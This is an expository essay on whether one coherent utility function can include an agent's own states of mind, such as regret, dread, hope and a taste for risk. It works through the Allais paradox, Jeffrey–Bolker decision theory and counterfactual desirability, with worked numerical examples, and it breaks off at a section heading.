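# Utility functions that are complex and depend on the agent's own mental states

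## What a utility function is and how a state of mind can enter it

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires relate to each other and to its choices. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. The theory's main tool is the utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that their expected value ranks the agent's options in its order of preference. In textbook examples the outcomes are often sums of money or goods. But people also act out of regret, hope, dread and a taste for risk, and they care about what they themselves believe and want. These concerns also affect one another. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether one utility function can represent all these concerns and still be coherent, partly because "utility", "complex" and "coherent" each have more than one meaning.

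### From preferences to numbers

To prefer one option to another is to find it more desirable or more worth choosing. Many economists equate preference with a disposition to choose, while most philosophers see it as a judgement that explains choice. An outcome is whatever the theory treats as the final object of value, and a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how lotteries turn a mere order into a measurement. A traveller likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam. That order leaves it open whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. So offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that leads to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she no longer minds which she gets. Suppose this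 happens at three quarters. Give Amsterdam the number 0 and Cardiff the number 1. The lottery is then worth ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾, and so is Bangkok. This weighted average is the lottery's expected utility. For a lottery L that yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the general formula is

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

The traveller's three numbers also determine what she should choose in cases she has not yet faced. An even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam has an expected utility of ½, so she should choose Bangkok instead. If the chance of Cardiff rises to nine in ten, she should take the lottery.

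Numbers that recorded only her order of preference could not do this work. Take two equally likely prizes numbered 2 and 4, which average 3, and another two numbered 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Relabel the 5 as 10. The order of the four prizes is the same as before, but now the second pair wins, with an average of 5. Early in the twentieth century the economist Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" held that choices reveal an order and nothing more. As the course notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explain, that view would have left the whole idea of maximising expected utility without a meaning. Frank Ramsey found the way out in 1926, by looking at choices under uncertainty, and John von Neumann later rediscovered it. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the version that most people now use in their 1944 book on game theory. It rests on four axioms:

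- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A for the agent, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's order, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion leaves the preference unchanged.

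The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. It covers a finite set of outcomes and every lottery built from them, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries.

Each of the four axioms can be questioned as a requirement of rationality. Completeness requires a rational person to be able to compare, for example, two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and it is not obvious that they must. Many decision theorists therefore require only that the agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without violating the other axioms, a condition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Continuity looks wrong to anyone who thinks that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for $10,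 though the same people will take such a chance when they cross a road to pick up a $10 note. Independence has famous counterexamples, most of them about risk. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* also lists a background assumption as a separate axiom, that a lottery over lotteries is exactly as good as the single lottery with the same overall chances. Someone who enjoys the suspense of a second draw violates this assumption.

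The function u is unique except for its scale and its zero point. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok has to get 4, and the new numbers (four times the old ones, plus one) work just as well. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way. It makes no sense to call 20 degrees Celsius "twice as hot" as 10, because in Fahrenheit the figures are 68 and 50. Likewise, it makes no sense to call one outcome twice as good as another on this scale, but we can compare the gaps between outcomes. We also can't use the numbers to compare people. Two travellers may share every preference, even over lotteries, while one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other would consider it only the least bad option.

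The theorem places no restriction on what an outcome is, which is its most important feature for the question of mental states. "Cardiff" can be an outcome, and as far as the mathematics goes, so can "Cardiff, in a foul mood, wishing I had chosen Bangkok".

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's probabilities come with the lotteries, as objective chances. Most decisions do not come labelled like that. A mountaineer who is thinking of trying for the summit has to rely on her own credence, that is, her degree of belief, that the weather will hold. Leonard Savage's theorem of 1954 covers such cases. He started from preferences between acts, each of which fixes an outcome for every possible state of the world, and derived from six axioms both a utility function and a single probability function to go with it. The underlying thought is simple: someone who would rather win a prize on heads than the same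 prize on tails presumably thinks heads more likely. Ramsey had already shown how to put a number on this. If an agent is indifferent between a reward *a* for certain and a gamble that pays *b* if X is true and *c* if it is false, then

credence in X = (u(a) − u(c)) / (u(b) − u(c))

With utilities of 0.3, 1 and 0, the credence is 0.3.

The inference assumes that the prize is worth the same whether X is true or false. A football fan who wins £20 because her team lost may be too miserable to enjoy the money, so if she prefers to bet on her team to win, that may reflect her mood after each result more than her forecast. Savage made it an axiom that an outcome has the same value in every state of the world. We can keep the axiom by including the fan's mood in the outcome, but this makes it harder to meet his requirement that, for every outcome, some act produces it in every state of the world.

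### Pleasure or preference

Until the early twentieth century, most writers took utility to be a psychological quantity, often pleasure minus pain. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the founders of modern utilitarianism, leaned towards the view that pleasure and pain are what matters morally and also what moves people to act. If utility is a psychological quantity, every utility function depends only on the agent's state of mind.

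In the modern sense, utility measures how much the agent wants an outcome, for whatever reason. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the examples of a mother who knowingly takes on hardship for her children and a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades. A hedonist may reply that such people always believe, wrongly, that the sacrifice will leave them better off. Perhaps they do, but that would be a fact about human beings that needs evidence, and it would not follow from the meaning of "utility". A hedonist may also reply that anyone who acts against her own pleasure is irrational, but the mistake seems to me to be in hedonism rather than in her choice.

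A person in an abusive relationship may do degrading things because she badly wants to please her partner. Her desires have gone wrong, but she may act on them perfectly consistently, and a utility function in the modern sense records only consistency.

So a feeling can enter the function as one motive among others, alongside moral commitments, bodily cravings and the kind of person the agent wants to be. Economists often use a narrower function, of material goods alone, which fails to account for some ordinary behaviour. In an example from the same notes, Emily cannot decide between a red mug and a blue one and more or less arbitrarily buys the red. A little later someone offers her £1 to swap, and she declines. If the red mug has the higher utility, she should not have been undecided, and if the two are equal, she should take the pound. Psychologists have suggested that people dislike the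 feeling of losing what they own, and also that they come to treat their belongings as part of themselves. On either account, Emily cares about giving up a mug as well as about having one, and she maximises expected utility once the outcomes include giving it up.

### Three ways for a state of mind to matter

A state of mind can be part of what the agent values. For example, a commuter takes the slow train because the fast one is crowded and makes her tense. She gives up twenty minutes to stay calm. Her utility function can have one term for time and another for calm, and the value of a minute need not change with her mood.

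Hunger works differently because it changes the value of something else. A sandwich is worth more to a hungry person than to someone who has just had lunch, even though the hungry person does not want to be hungry. The utility function needs a value for each combination of food and hunger, such as a sandwich when hungry or a sandwich when full, because separate terms for the two cannot capture this effect. This pattern is called state-dependent utility. The state can also be outside the agent, as when lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one.

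The case is harder when the choice itself brings about the state of mind. An exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone ordering tonight's drinks in advance. When sober, she prefers one drink to none or two, but after one drink she often wants another. She should order one by her present tastes, but two may well be better by the tastes she will have this evening. The axioms constrain each set of preferences separately and don't determine which set she should use when ordering.

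In the remaining case, the value of a gamble depends on what the agent believes about it, as with dread, where the belief itself harms her. This differs from the more ordinary way that desires depend on beliefs. Someone who wants a hammer to hang a picture will lose interest in it when she learns that the wall is concrete. Expected utility theory handles this by lowering the probability that the hammer will help, while the value of having the picture on the wall stays the same.

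Suppose a tenant will learn in a month whether her landlord is selling the flat and she has to leave. Staying has a utility of 0 and leaving has a utility of −2. If she spends the month facing an even chance of having to leave, dread lowers her utility by a further 2, but a definite answer either way would prevent the dread. The even chance is then worth ½ × 0 + ½ × (−2) − 2 = −3, which is less than −2, so she would rather learn today that she has to leave. Fixed utilities for "stay" and "leave" can't produce that ranking, because an average of two numbers is never lower than both. Her preference also violates the independence axiom, which implies that if she prefers staying to leaving, she should prefer an even chance of staying to certainly leaving.

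According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the probabilities in the formula can be objective chances, the agent's actual degrees of belief, or the degrees of belief that her evidence warrants. The tenant's dread depends on her actual degrees of belief. If she misreads a letter and wrongly concludes that the landlord plans to sell, her month is just as bad as if the plan were real.

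### What "complex" and "coherent" can mean

A person has many motives but makes one choice at a time, so the motives must somehow combine into an overall ranking. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* allows that psychology might find "23 distinct factors" that strengthen and inhibit one another, but would still summarize the whole network in a single utility function. A function may therefore be complex because its terms interact, as when the utility of food depends on hunger.

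A utility function may also be complex because its description is long. If 23 yes-or-no factors each add a fixed amount, 23 numbers describe the function. If every combination of factors can have its own value, the description needs 2²³, or 8,388,608, numbers. A function can have a long description with no interaction between its factors, as in a plain sum of a million terms, or a short description with a lot of interaction, as in a rule that multiplies all the factors.

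A utility function can even be so complex that no procedure can compute it. One example assigns 1 to every computer program that eventually stops and 0 to every program that runs forever. Each program has a definite value, but Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no general method could find it for every program. An agent could still have preferences that match this function, at least in theory.

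"Coherent" is harder to define. In the most common technical use, an agent is coherent if its preferences satisfy the axioms. Whether they do depends on both the preferences and how outcomes are described. The tenant is not coherent if the only outcomes are "stay" and "leave".

In a more practical sense, an agent is coherent if nobody can lead it into a sure loss. The usual illustration is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it certainly worse off. An agent that prefers A to C, C to B and B to A will pay to trade C for A, A for B and B for C, ending up with what it started with and less money. This sense of coherence is about what happens to the agent over a sequence of choices, and deriving each of the axioms from it requires an argument.

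A utility function that refers to the agent's own mind may not be well defined. Suppose someone's enjoyment of a party depends on how much she expected to enjoy it, and she predicts her enjoyment correctly. If her enjoyment equals 10 minus what she expected, the only consistent figure is 5. If it equals what she expected plus 1, no figure is consistent. If it equals what she expected, every figure is consistent. So self-reference gives the party a single utility in some cases, but none or many in others. Checking the axioms cannot reveal the problem, because they apply only once the outcomes and the preferences between them are specified.

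Finally, some people call a theory of an agent coherent only if it excludes something the agent might do. If "leaving after a month of dread" counts as a separate outcome from "leaving", the tenant's preference no longer violates independence. Emily's apparent violation could be removed the same way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry that any apparent violation disappears under a suitable description of the options. If someone redraws the outcomes after each surprising choice, the agent will satisfy the axioms whatever it does, so the theory excludes nothing.

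## The case that outcomes may include states of mind

There are good reasons to let people describe outcomes freely in decision theory, although this freedom raises the worry that redescription makes the theory empty. Because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem puts no limit on what an outcome can be, it covers an agent who would rather have £85 and stay calm than have £100 and be tense.

Savage (1972) defined outcomes just as broadly in *Foundations of Statistics*. He called them "consequences" and wrote, "A consequence is anything that may happen to the person." He suggested "states of the person" as another name, and his examples include money, health, the approval of friends and the will of God.

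Savage also had a technical reason to describe outcomes by what the person experiences. In one of his examples, someone going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. If owning the suit counts as an outcome, its value depends on whether there is water at the picnic, which breaks his axiom that an outcome has the same value in every state of the world. He therefore treated buying the suit as an act. His outcomes included experiences such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on the beach with a useless new racket while the friends swim, and he described them this way before anyone raised the subject of regret.

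Economists often count only material goods as outcomes, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a reason for this. If each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last, this restriction lets them derive results such as the law of demand, that people buy less of a good when its price rises. But a general theory of how beliefs and desires fit together with choice has a different purpose. If its outcomes included only goods, it would count anyone who dislikes regret or cares about fairness as incoherent, even if that person's desires were perfectly consistent. Some economists keep the utility of goods as it is and add a separate term for one further concern, such as anticipated regret, but they then need a new term for each additional concern.

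### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known test case in 1953. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky reported giving 72 people a version with smaller prizes. The choices were hypothetical, and the amounts were in Israeli pounds, when the median family took home about 3,000 a month.

One question offered £2,400 for certain, or a gamble with a 33% chance of £2,500, a 66% chance of £2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The other offered a 34% chance of £2,400 or a 33% chance of £2,500, with nothing otherwise. It helps to imagine a draw from a hundred numbered tickets, as the philosophers Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, do:

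| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| 99% gamble | nothing | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| 34% gamble | £2,400 | £2,400 | nothing |
| 33% gamble | nothing | £2,500 | nothing |

In the experiment, 82% of subjects took the certain £2,400 over the 99% gamble, 83% took the 33% gamble over the 34% gamble, and 61% did both.

No utility function for money fits the pair. Anyone who takes the certain £2,400 must have

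u(2,400) > 0.33·u(2,500) + 0.66·u(2,400) + 0.01·u(0)

Subtracting 0.66·u(2,400) from both sides leaves

0.34·u(2,400) > 0.33·u(2,500) + 0.01·u(0)

Anyone who takes the 33% gamble must have

0.33·u(2,500) + 0.67·u(0) > 0.34·u(2,400) + 0.66·u(0)

and subtracting 0.66·u(0) from both sides gives exactly the reverse of the previous inequality. It makes no difference how quickly the value of money tails off, or how much the person hates ending up with nothing.

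In each question in the table, both options pay the same on tickets 35 to 100, £2,400 in one question and nothing in the other. Without that column, the two questions are identical. The independence axiom implies that an agent may ignore what its options have in common, but most of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects did not ignore it. The effect does not depend on money, since Kahneman and Tversky found a similar pattern with holidays as prizes.

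Savage himself made the Allais choices. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that Allais put two such questions to him over lunch at a Paris conference in May 1952, and that his answers violated one of the axioms he had come to present. Savage later wrote that he still felt drawn to those answers, but that he had corrected an error by reversing one of them. Hammond (2022) relates in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* that Savage compared the error to that of a man who adds a $93.85 radio when buying a new car because the difference in price seems trifling, though he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car.

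Savage could have defended his original answers with his own definition of an outcome. Someone who turns down a guaranteed £2,400 and then draws ticket 1 gets nothing and knows she could have had the money. Someone who loses with the 33% gamble also gets nothing, but she would very probably have lost with the 34% gamble too. If regret matters to her, these are different outcomes.

Let £2,500 have a utility of 100, £2,400 a utility of 96 and plain nothing a utility of 0, and let regret at having refused a certain £2,400 cost a further r. Then

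EU(99% gamble) = 0.33 × 100 + 0.66 × 96 − 0.01 × r = 96.36 − 0.01r

The certain £2,400 is worth 96, so she should take it whenever r is greater than 36. In the other question neither option is a certain sum, so no utility is subtracted for regret. The 33% gamble is worth 33 and the 34% gamble 32.64, so she should take the first. With r above 36, both popular choices maximise her expected utility.

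A loss of 36 from regret is more than a third of the difference in utility between winning nothing and winning £2,500. It has to be that large because she has only a 1% chance of suffering it. But the figure is very sensitive to the other utilities. If £2,400 is worth 97 instead of 96, any loss from regret above 2 is enough. So her choices are compatible with regret, but we can infer very little from them about how strong the regret is.

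They also don't show whether regret was the cause. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about losses, 92% of 95 subjects preferred an 80% chance of losing £4,000 to losing £3,000 for certain. Someone who takes the gamble and loses the larger sum has something to regret, so regret alone should have made the gamble less popular. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people give certainty too much weight, which makes sure gains more attractive and sure losses more repellent. The redescription shows that someone who minds regret enough can make both Allais choices coherently, but most people who make them may have another reason.

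### Outcomes that no act can produce

Outcomes that include regret cause trouble in Savage's theorem because of how he compares outcomes. He uses constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state of the world. An agent prefers outcome A to outcome B if it prefers the constant act that gives A to the constant act that gives B. Roughly, preferring one act to another means choosing it when only those two are available.

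Suppose we want to compare "nothing, with regret at having refused a certain £2,400" with a plain £50. The agent has to choose between an act that always leads to the regretful outcome and an act that always pays £50. But if these are the only acts available, nobody has offered her £2,400, so she can't have refused it. The theorem therefore requires a preference about an option that could not exist. Relief creates a similar problem, because an act that always leads to "£2,400, with relief that ticket 1 did not come up" would have to do so even when ticket 1 did come up.

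Von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach does not use such constant acts, but it requires lotteries between any two outcomes, and some of these are impossible too. Consider a coin toss between "£2,400, having taken the certain money" and "nothing, having refused the certain money". Anyone who chooses the toss has not taken the certain money, so heads cannot lead to the first outcome. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the same point with a mother who has one treat and two children, and who would rather toss a coin for it than pick a child. If "Abbie gets the treat without a coin toss" and "Ben gets the treat without a coin toss" are outcomes, a lottery between them would be a chance process that ends in no chance process having taken place. We can hardly expect the mother to have a view on how good that would be. So completeness, which requires her to rank every lottery, looks much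 less reasonable once outcomes can include anything she cares about. If we leave out the impossible lotteries, most of the other axioms become problematic instead. The book accepts this as a real drawback of the permissive view, because we lose a popular way of measuring utility and a popular argument for maximising it.

John Broome proposed in 1991 that outcomes should mention regret and fairness when the agent cares about them. Bradley and Stefánsson report that he himself noticed a tension between this proposal and what he called the rectangular field assumption, that the agent has preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states. Broome had pointed out in an earlier paper, *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (1990), that even ordinary outcomes lead to strange gambles. One of them gives the agent fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. A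 coin toss can't determine the weather, so the agent has to imagine being offered a gamble that the laws of nature rule out.

A defender of the permissive view can reply that such preferences may be hypothetical. People often know what they would choose in situations they will never face, and Kahneman and Tversky's subjects made choices about money they would not receive. Savage approved of asking a person what she would do in a given situation, and thought this "just the right" method for someone using the theory to check her own decisions for consistency.

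The appeal to hypothetical preferences works for the weather gamble, because we can imagine a coin that controls the weather and decide whether we would want to toss it. It also works for regret if the outcome is only the feeling, because a false memory could produce the same feeling in someone who never had the offer. It fails if the outcome includes the refusal itself, because we cannot imagine a situation in which the agent refused an offer that nobody made, or both took the certain money and turned it down.

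Another way out, taken by the economist Hammond, is to drop the assumption that every outcome must be available in every state. Relief at escaping ticket 1 then need only be possible on the other tickets. But to get a single utility function, Hammond assumes the agent has one overall ranking of lotteries, including those that mix prizes from different states. His approach removes the impossible constant acts, but the agent must still rank lotteries that could yield either an outcome possible only on ticket 1 or an outcome possible only on the others.

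### A theory without constant acts

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory that avoids the problem, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms in the 1960s. In this theory, preferences, credences and utilities apply to propositions, such as "I go for a swim with friends" or "I regret my choice tonight". Roughly, an agent prefers one proposition to another if they would be more pleased to learn that the first is true. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true at will.

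Jeffrey's word for the utility of a proposition is desirability. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the possible worlds in which A is true, that is, the complete ways things could be if A holds, then

Des(A) = Des(w₁)·Prob(w₁ given A) + Des(w₂)·Prob(w₂ given A) + …

In practice the agent can group the worlds into a few cases. Suppose someone has a job interview tomorrow. She thinks she has a 70% chance of getting the job if she is calm and a 40% chance if she is tense. The job is worth 8 to her and being calm is worth 2, whatever else happens. Then

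Des(I am calm) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

Des(I am tense) = 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 0 = 3.2

The gap is 4.4. Calm is worth 2 to her for its own sake, and her better chance of getting the job adds the other 2.4. The formula treats her state of mind the same way it treats the job.

Outcomes have no special place in Jeffrey's theory. Broome explains why, using Savage's example of a refreshing swim. How good the swim is depends on the chance of getting cramp, and how bad cramp is depends on the chance of drowning. Bolker's axioms assume that every proposition can be divided further in this way, so the agent never reaches a final outcome whose value is independent of her beliefs. This suits an agent with many interacting concerns. In Savage's theory, an outcome must specify everything that matters to her, and Bradley and Stefánsson remark that real agents rarely manage to specify so much. In Jeffrey's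 theory, the desirability of a proposition does not depend on how she divides up the possibilities. As long as her credences and desirabilities fit the formula, "I am calm" has a desirability of 7.6 whether she considers the job, the weather or both.

Jeffrey and Bolker replace lotteries with propositions joined by "or". A coin toss between "I take the certain £2,400" and "I refuse it and win nothing" is impossible, but "either I take the certain £2,400, or I refuse it and win nothing" is a proposition that might well be true. Taking the money is worth 96, and if regret lowers utility by 40, refusing and losing is worth −40. If the agent thinks she is nine times as likely to take the money as to refuse it and lose, the proposition is worth 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × (−40) = 82.4. Whenever two propositions are possible, so is the proposition that one or the other is true, so the agent never has to imagine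 an impossible gamble.

Besides completeness, transitivity and a form of continuity, Bolker needed two axioms. One of these, averaging, requires that if an agent prefers A to B, and they cannot both be true, she ranks "A or B" between them. This is much weaker than independence because the agent always weighs A and B by her own credences, whereas independence covers mixtures in any proportion.

Bolker's other axiom, impartiality, connects preference with belief. Suppose we join each of two equally bad pieces of news by "or" to the same piece of good news. If the agent finds the two combinations equally desirable, the bad pieces must be equally probable, because the more probable one would make its combination less desirable. Impartiality requires this test to give the same result whichever piece of good news we use. Broome finds the axiom unsatisfactory because it makes sense only to someone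 who already accepts that desirability is an average, which the axioms are supposed to establish. He adds that one of Savage's axioms has the same defect.

The theory also offers a way to discover how finely an agent divides outcomes. Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, describe Eve, who has sent a paper to a journal and cares only about whether it is accepted, rejected or sent back for revision. Adding a further detail, such as that Alice was the editor, makes "accepted" no more or less desirable to her, so "accepted" is a complete outcome. "I win nothing" would fail this test for someone who minds regret, because she would rather hear that she won nothing when no certain sum was on offer than that she won nothing after refusing £2,400. Her preferences about what to hear give evidence of how she divides outcomes that is separate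 from her choices between gambles. This evidence helps answer the objection that redescribing outcomes can reconcile any preference with expected utility theory.

### What the theory gives up

Jeffrey and Bolker's theory determines credences and utilities less precisely than Savage's does. Suppose an agent's mood tomorrow will be good, flat or bad. Here are two accounts of her state of mind:

| Mood | Credence (even account) | Utility (even account) | Credence (hopeful account) | Utility (hopeful account) |
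|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Flat | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Bad | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |

On the even account, she thinks the three moods equally likely, and a bad mood is as far below a flat one as a good mood is above it. On the hopeful account, she thinks a good mood three times as likely as a bad one, but a good mood would please her less than on the even account and a bad mood would trouble her more. Both accounts give the same ranking of every proposition about her mood, so we cannot tell from her preferences which one is correct. For example, "good or flat" is worth ½ on the even account and ⅖ on the hopeful one, but on both it ranks between "good" and "flat".

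The general rule is simple if we set the scale so that the average utility over all possibilities is 0. For a suitable number c, we can replace each credence and utility with

new credence = Prob × (1 + c·U)

new utility = U / (1 + c·U)

and the agent's ranking stays the same. The hopeful account comes from the even one with c = ½. Any c will do that keeps every credence above zero. Samet and Schmeidler show that, when there are finitely many outcomes, all the accounts that fit an agent's preferences lie along a line, and that the more optimistic the credences, the less content the utilities: moving up from an already good outcome counts for less, compared with escaping from a bad one.

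There is an exception when the agent's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. The credences are then unique, and the utilities are as well determined as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. But Broome notes that nobody has explained intuitively what preferences must be like for this to hold. Samet and Schmeidler recover a unique pair of credences and utilities by comparing what the agent finds desirable under many different acts and requiring those rankings to agree. In general, the older theories are more precise because they use more data, including preferences over impossible gambles, which an agent may decline to rank.

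The loss hardly matters for deciding what to do, since the same choices are best on every account that fits her preferences. It matters more to anyone who wants to learn about her mind, because the theory does not separate hopefulness from discontent. The preferences are also harder to observe. We can watch someone choose between two gambles, but we usually have to ask her whether she would rather learn that she will be calm or that the weather will be fine.

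Jeffrey's formula can also make an act look good because it is a sign of something good. Suppose calm people tend to arrive early for interviews. Arriving early would then be evidence that our candidate is calm, so the formula rates it more highly, even if arriving early doesn't calm her. Broome discusses a clearer case, in which twins who think alike must each act nicely or nastily. Each gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, she gets 7 and the other gets 0. If one twin is 90% sure that the other will do the same as she does, being nice has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and being nasty has a desirability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But her choice has no effect on her sister's, and whatever her sister does, she gets more by being nasty.

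Most people conclude that a selfish twin should be nasty. Broome answers that Jeffrey's theory may be wrong about what to do but still right about what is good, since the twin would have every reason to be pleased to learn that she was going to be nice. On that reading, the theory measures how welcome calm would be to the candidate, and she needs a separate account of cause and effect to decide whether arriving early would make her calm.

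### What would otherwise have happened

Jeffrey's theory allows outcomes to include regret but doesn't explain what makes those outcomes worse. Bradley and Stefánsson think an explanation is needed. Adding "with regret" or "fairly" to an outcome only labels it, and they want to know which features of the situation make the outcome better or worse.

The feeling of regret may not be the right feature to include in the outcome. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone near the end of her life who faces the Allais choices on behalf of her children. The draw will take place after her death, and nobody will tell the children about it, so no one will feel frustration or regret. Yet she may still want the certain money in one choice and the 33% gamble in the other. The book suggests that she cares whether she ran an avoidable risk, and that this should be part of the outcome.

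Bradley and Stefánsson propose that the desirability of what happens can depend on what would have happened otherwise. For example, someone might choose an exciting but insecure job over a secure one, and then lose it. Her situation may be worse if she would still be employed had she chosen the secure job than if she would have been unemployed either way. They represent this by describing each possibility with at least two worlds, the actual one and the one that would have been actual if some supposition had been true. Credences and desirabilities apply to these combinations of worlds, and Jeffrey's formula then works as before.

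For the Allais choices, the relevant comparison is between two ways of gambling and winning nothing:

- She gambled and won nothing, and if she had chosen differently she would have been certain to win something.
- She gambled and won nothing, and if she had chosen differently she would still not have been certain to win anything.

If losing a certain win is worth −40 and the other loss is worth 0, the 99% gamble is worth 96.36 − 0.40 = 95.96, just below the value of the certain £2,400, and the 33% gamble still beats the 34% gamble. The arithmetic is the same as with regret, but none of the terms represents a feeling. This description also fits the dying parent, since it will be true that her children would have been certain of the money, even though nobody will ever be upset about it.

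The word "certain" is essential here. If she chooses the 33% gamble and ticket 1 comes up, she would have won £2,400 with the 34% gamble, just as she would have won £2,400 with the certain option in the other question. If she minded only the money she would have had on that ticket, the cost would apply equally in both questions. It would then have to be above 36 to make her take the certain £2,400 and below 36 to make her take the 33% gamble, which is impossible. The questions differ in whether the option she rejected would have paid out on every ticket.

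The same approach covers a problem about fairness that the economist Peter Diamond raised in 1967. Ann and Bob both need a kidney, their claims are equal, and the hospital has only one. Many people would rather toss a coin than give it directly to either. If the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", the toss can't be better than both, since its value is an average of theirs. But suppose Bob getting the kidney is worth 10 if Ann would have got it had the coin landed the other way, and 8 if she never had a chance. If the same values apply when Ann gets it, the toss is worth 10 and a direct gift 8. Broome's approach would add regret to the outcomes in Allais's case and fairness in Diamond's. Bradley and Stefánsson handle both cases by letting the value of an outcome depend on what would have happened otherwise, and they prove with a small example that preferences of this kind can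 satisfy all of Bolker's axioms. They leave it to psychology and moral philosophy to explain why people care about what might have been.

Some economists and philosophers have thought it irrational to care about what might have happened. Paul Samuelson argued in 1952 that since a coin cannot land both heads and tails, the prize for tails should not "contaminate" the choice between prizes for heads. Broome asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. But what a person gave up may still matter to her, even though the two prizes can never combine as bread and butter do. A patient who dies after losing a fair draw had a chance of living, unlike one who dies because the hospital simply chose someone else. People can see a difference between these deaths without being confused about which events took place.

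Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. Much of their disagreement with the permissive view is about words, because they reserve "expected utility" for theories in which an act's value is a sum of separate contributions from each state of the world. Broome and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treat Jeffrey's formula as a version of expected utility theory, and by that standard the Allais chooser does maximise expected utility. Jeffrey himself, however, agreed with Savage that the Allais choices reveal an error.

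What the agent should choose can depend on whether the outcome includes a feeling or a fact about what might have been. Suppose a pill would prevent her from feeling any regret about the draw. If she minds only the feeling, r falls to 0, the 99% gamble is worth 96.36 against 96 for the certain £2,400, and she should take the pill and gamble. If she minds having given up a certain win, the pill changes nothing and she should still take the £2,400.

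## The case that a taste for risk contradicts expected utility

Regret is about a particular result, so it is easy to include in an outcome such as "nothing, with regret". The thrill or unease of taking a chance is harder to include, because it belongs to the lottery as a whole and the agent feels it whichever prize she wins. In their 1944 book, von Neumann and Morgenstern asked whether a person might like or dislike the mere act of taking a chance, and replied that nobody could formulate a "specific utility of gambling" without contradiction "on this level".

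Expected utility theory already allows ordinary caution. Suppose the utility of a sum of money is its square root. A coin toss between £100 and nothing is then worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, the same as £25 for certain, although the toss pays £50 on average. Someone with this utility function prefers a certain £30 to the toss because the first pounds matter more to her than later ones. Someone with the taste for risk at issue here would instead value a lottery above or below the average utility of its prizes simply because it is a lottery.

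Von Neumann and Morgenstern didn't deny that people have a taste for risk. They said they had practically defined utility as the quantity for which taking expected values is legitimate. They thought their axioms were plausible unless economists adopted a much more refined psychology. They thought the axiom that came closest to excluding a utility of gambling was the one that treats a lottery over lotteries as a single lottery.

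A simple example contradicts that axiom. Suppose every draw gives someone 1 unit of pleasure, and a prize is worth 40. A single draw with a quarter chance of the prize is worth ¼ × 40 + 1 = 11. She would have the same chance if she had to win two coin tosses in a row, with the second held only if she wins the first. That is worth 1 + ½ × (½ × 40 + 1) = 11.5. The axiom treats the two as the same lottery, so that lottery would need two different values.

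Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004), in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, note that von Neumann and Morgenstern later suggested giving up this axiom to allow for a utility of gambling. "On this level" may therefore mean "as long as a lottery is only a list of prizes and chances". Diecidue and colleagues also speculate that von Neumann and Morgenstern had foreseen a conflict with stochastic dominance, a more basic principle that applies even to a single draw.

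The economist John Harsanyi took the remark as a limit on what the theory covers. In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare* (1987), he writes that the theory disregards any utility or disutility in the act of gambling itself, and that people who overlook this often misinterpret its utility functions. On this reading, the utilities measure only how much the agent cares about the prizes, so someone who goes to a casino for the excitement isn't a counterexample to the theory.

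The economist William Fellner thought this gave up a lot for simplicity. In *An Operational Approach to Uncertainty, Utility, and Subjective Probability*, he connected the utility of gambling with what Ramsey had called the "love or hatred of excitement". Fellner took both phrases to refer to people's reaction to uncertainty itself, which a theory of choice under uncertainty can hardly set aside.

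### One function for sure things and another for lotteries

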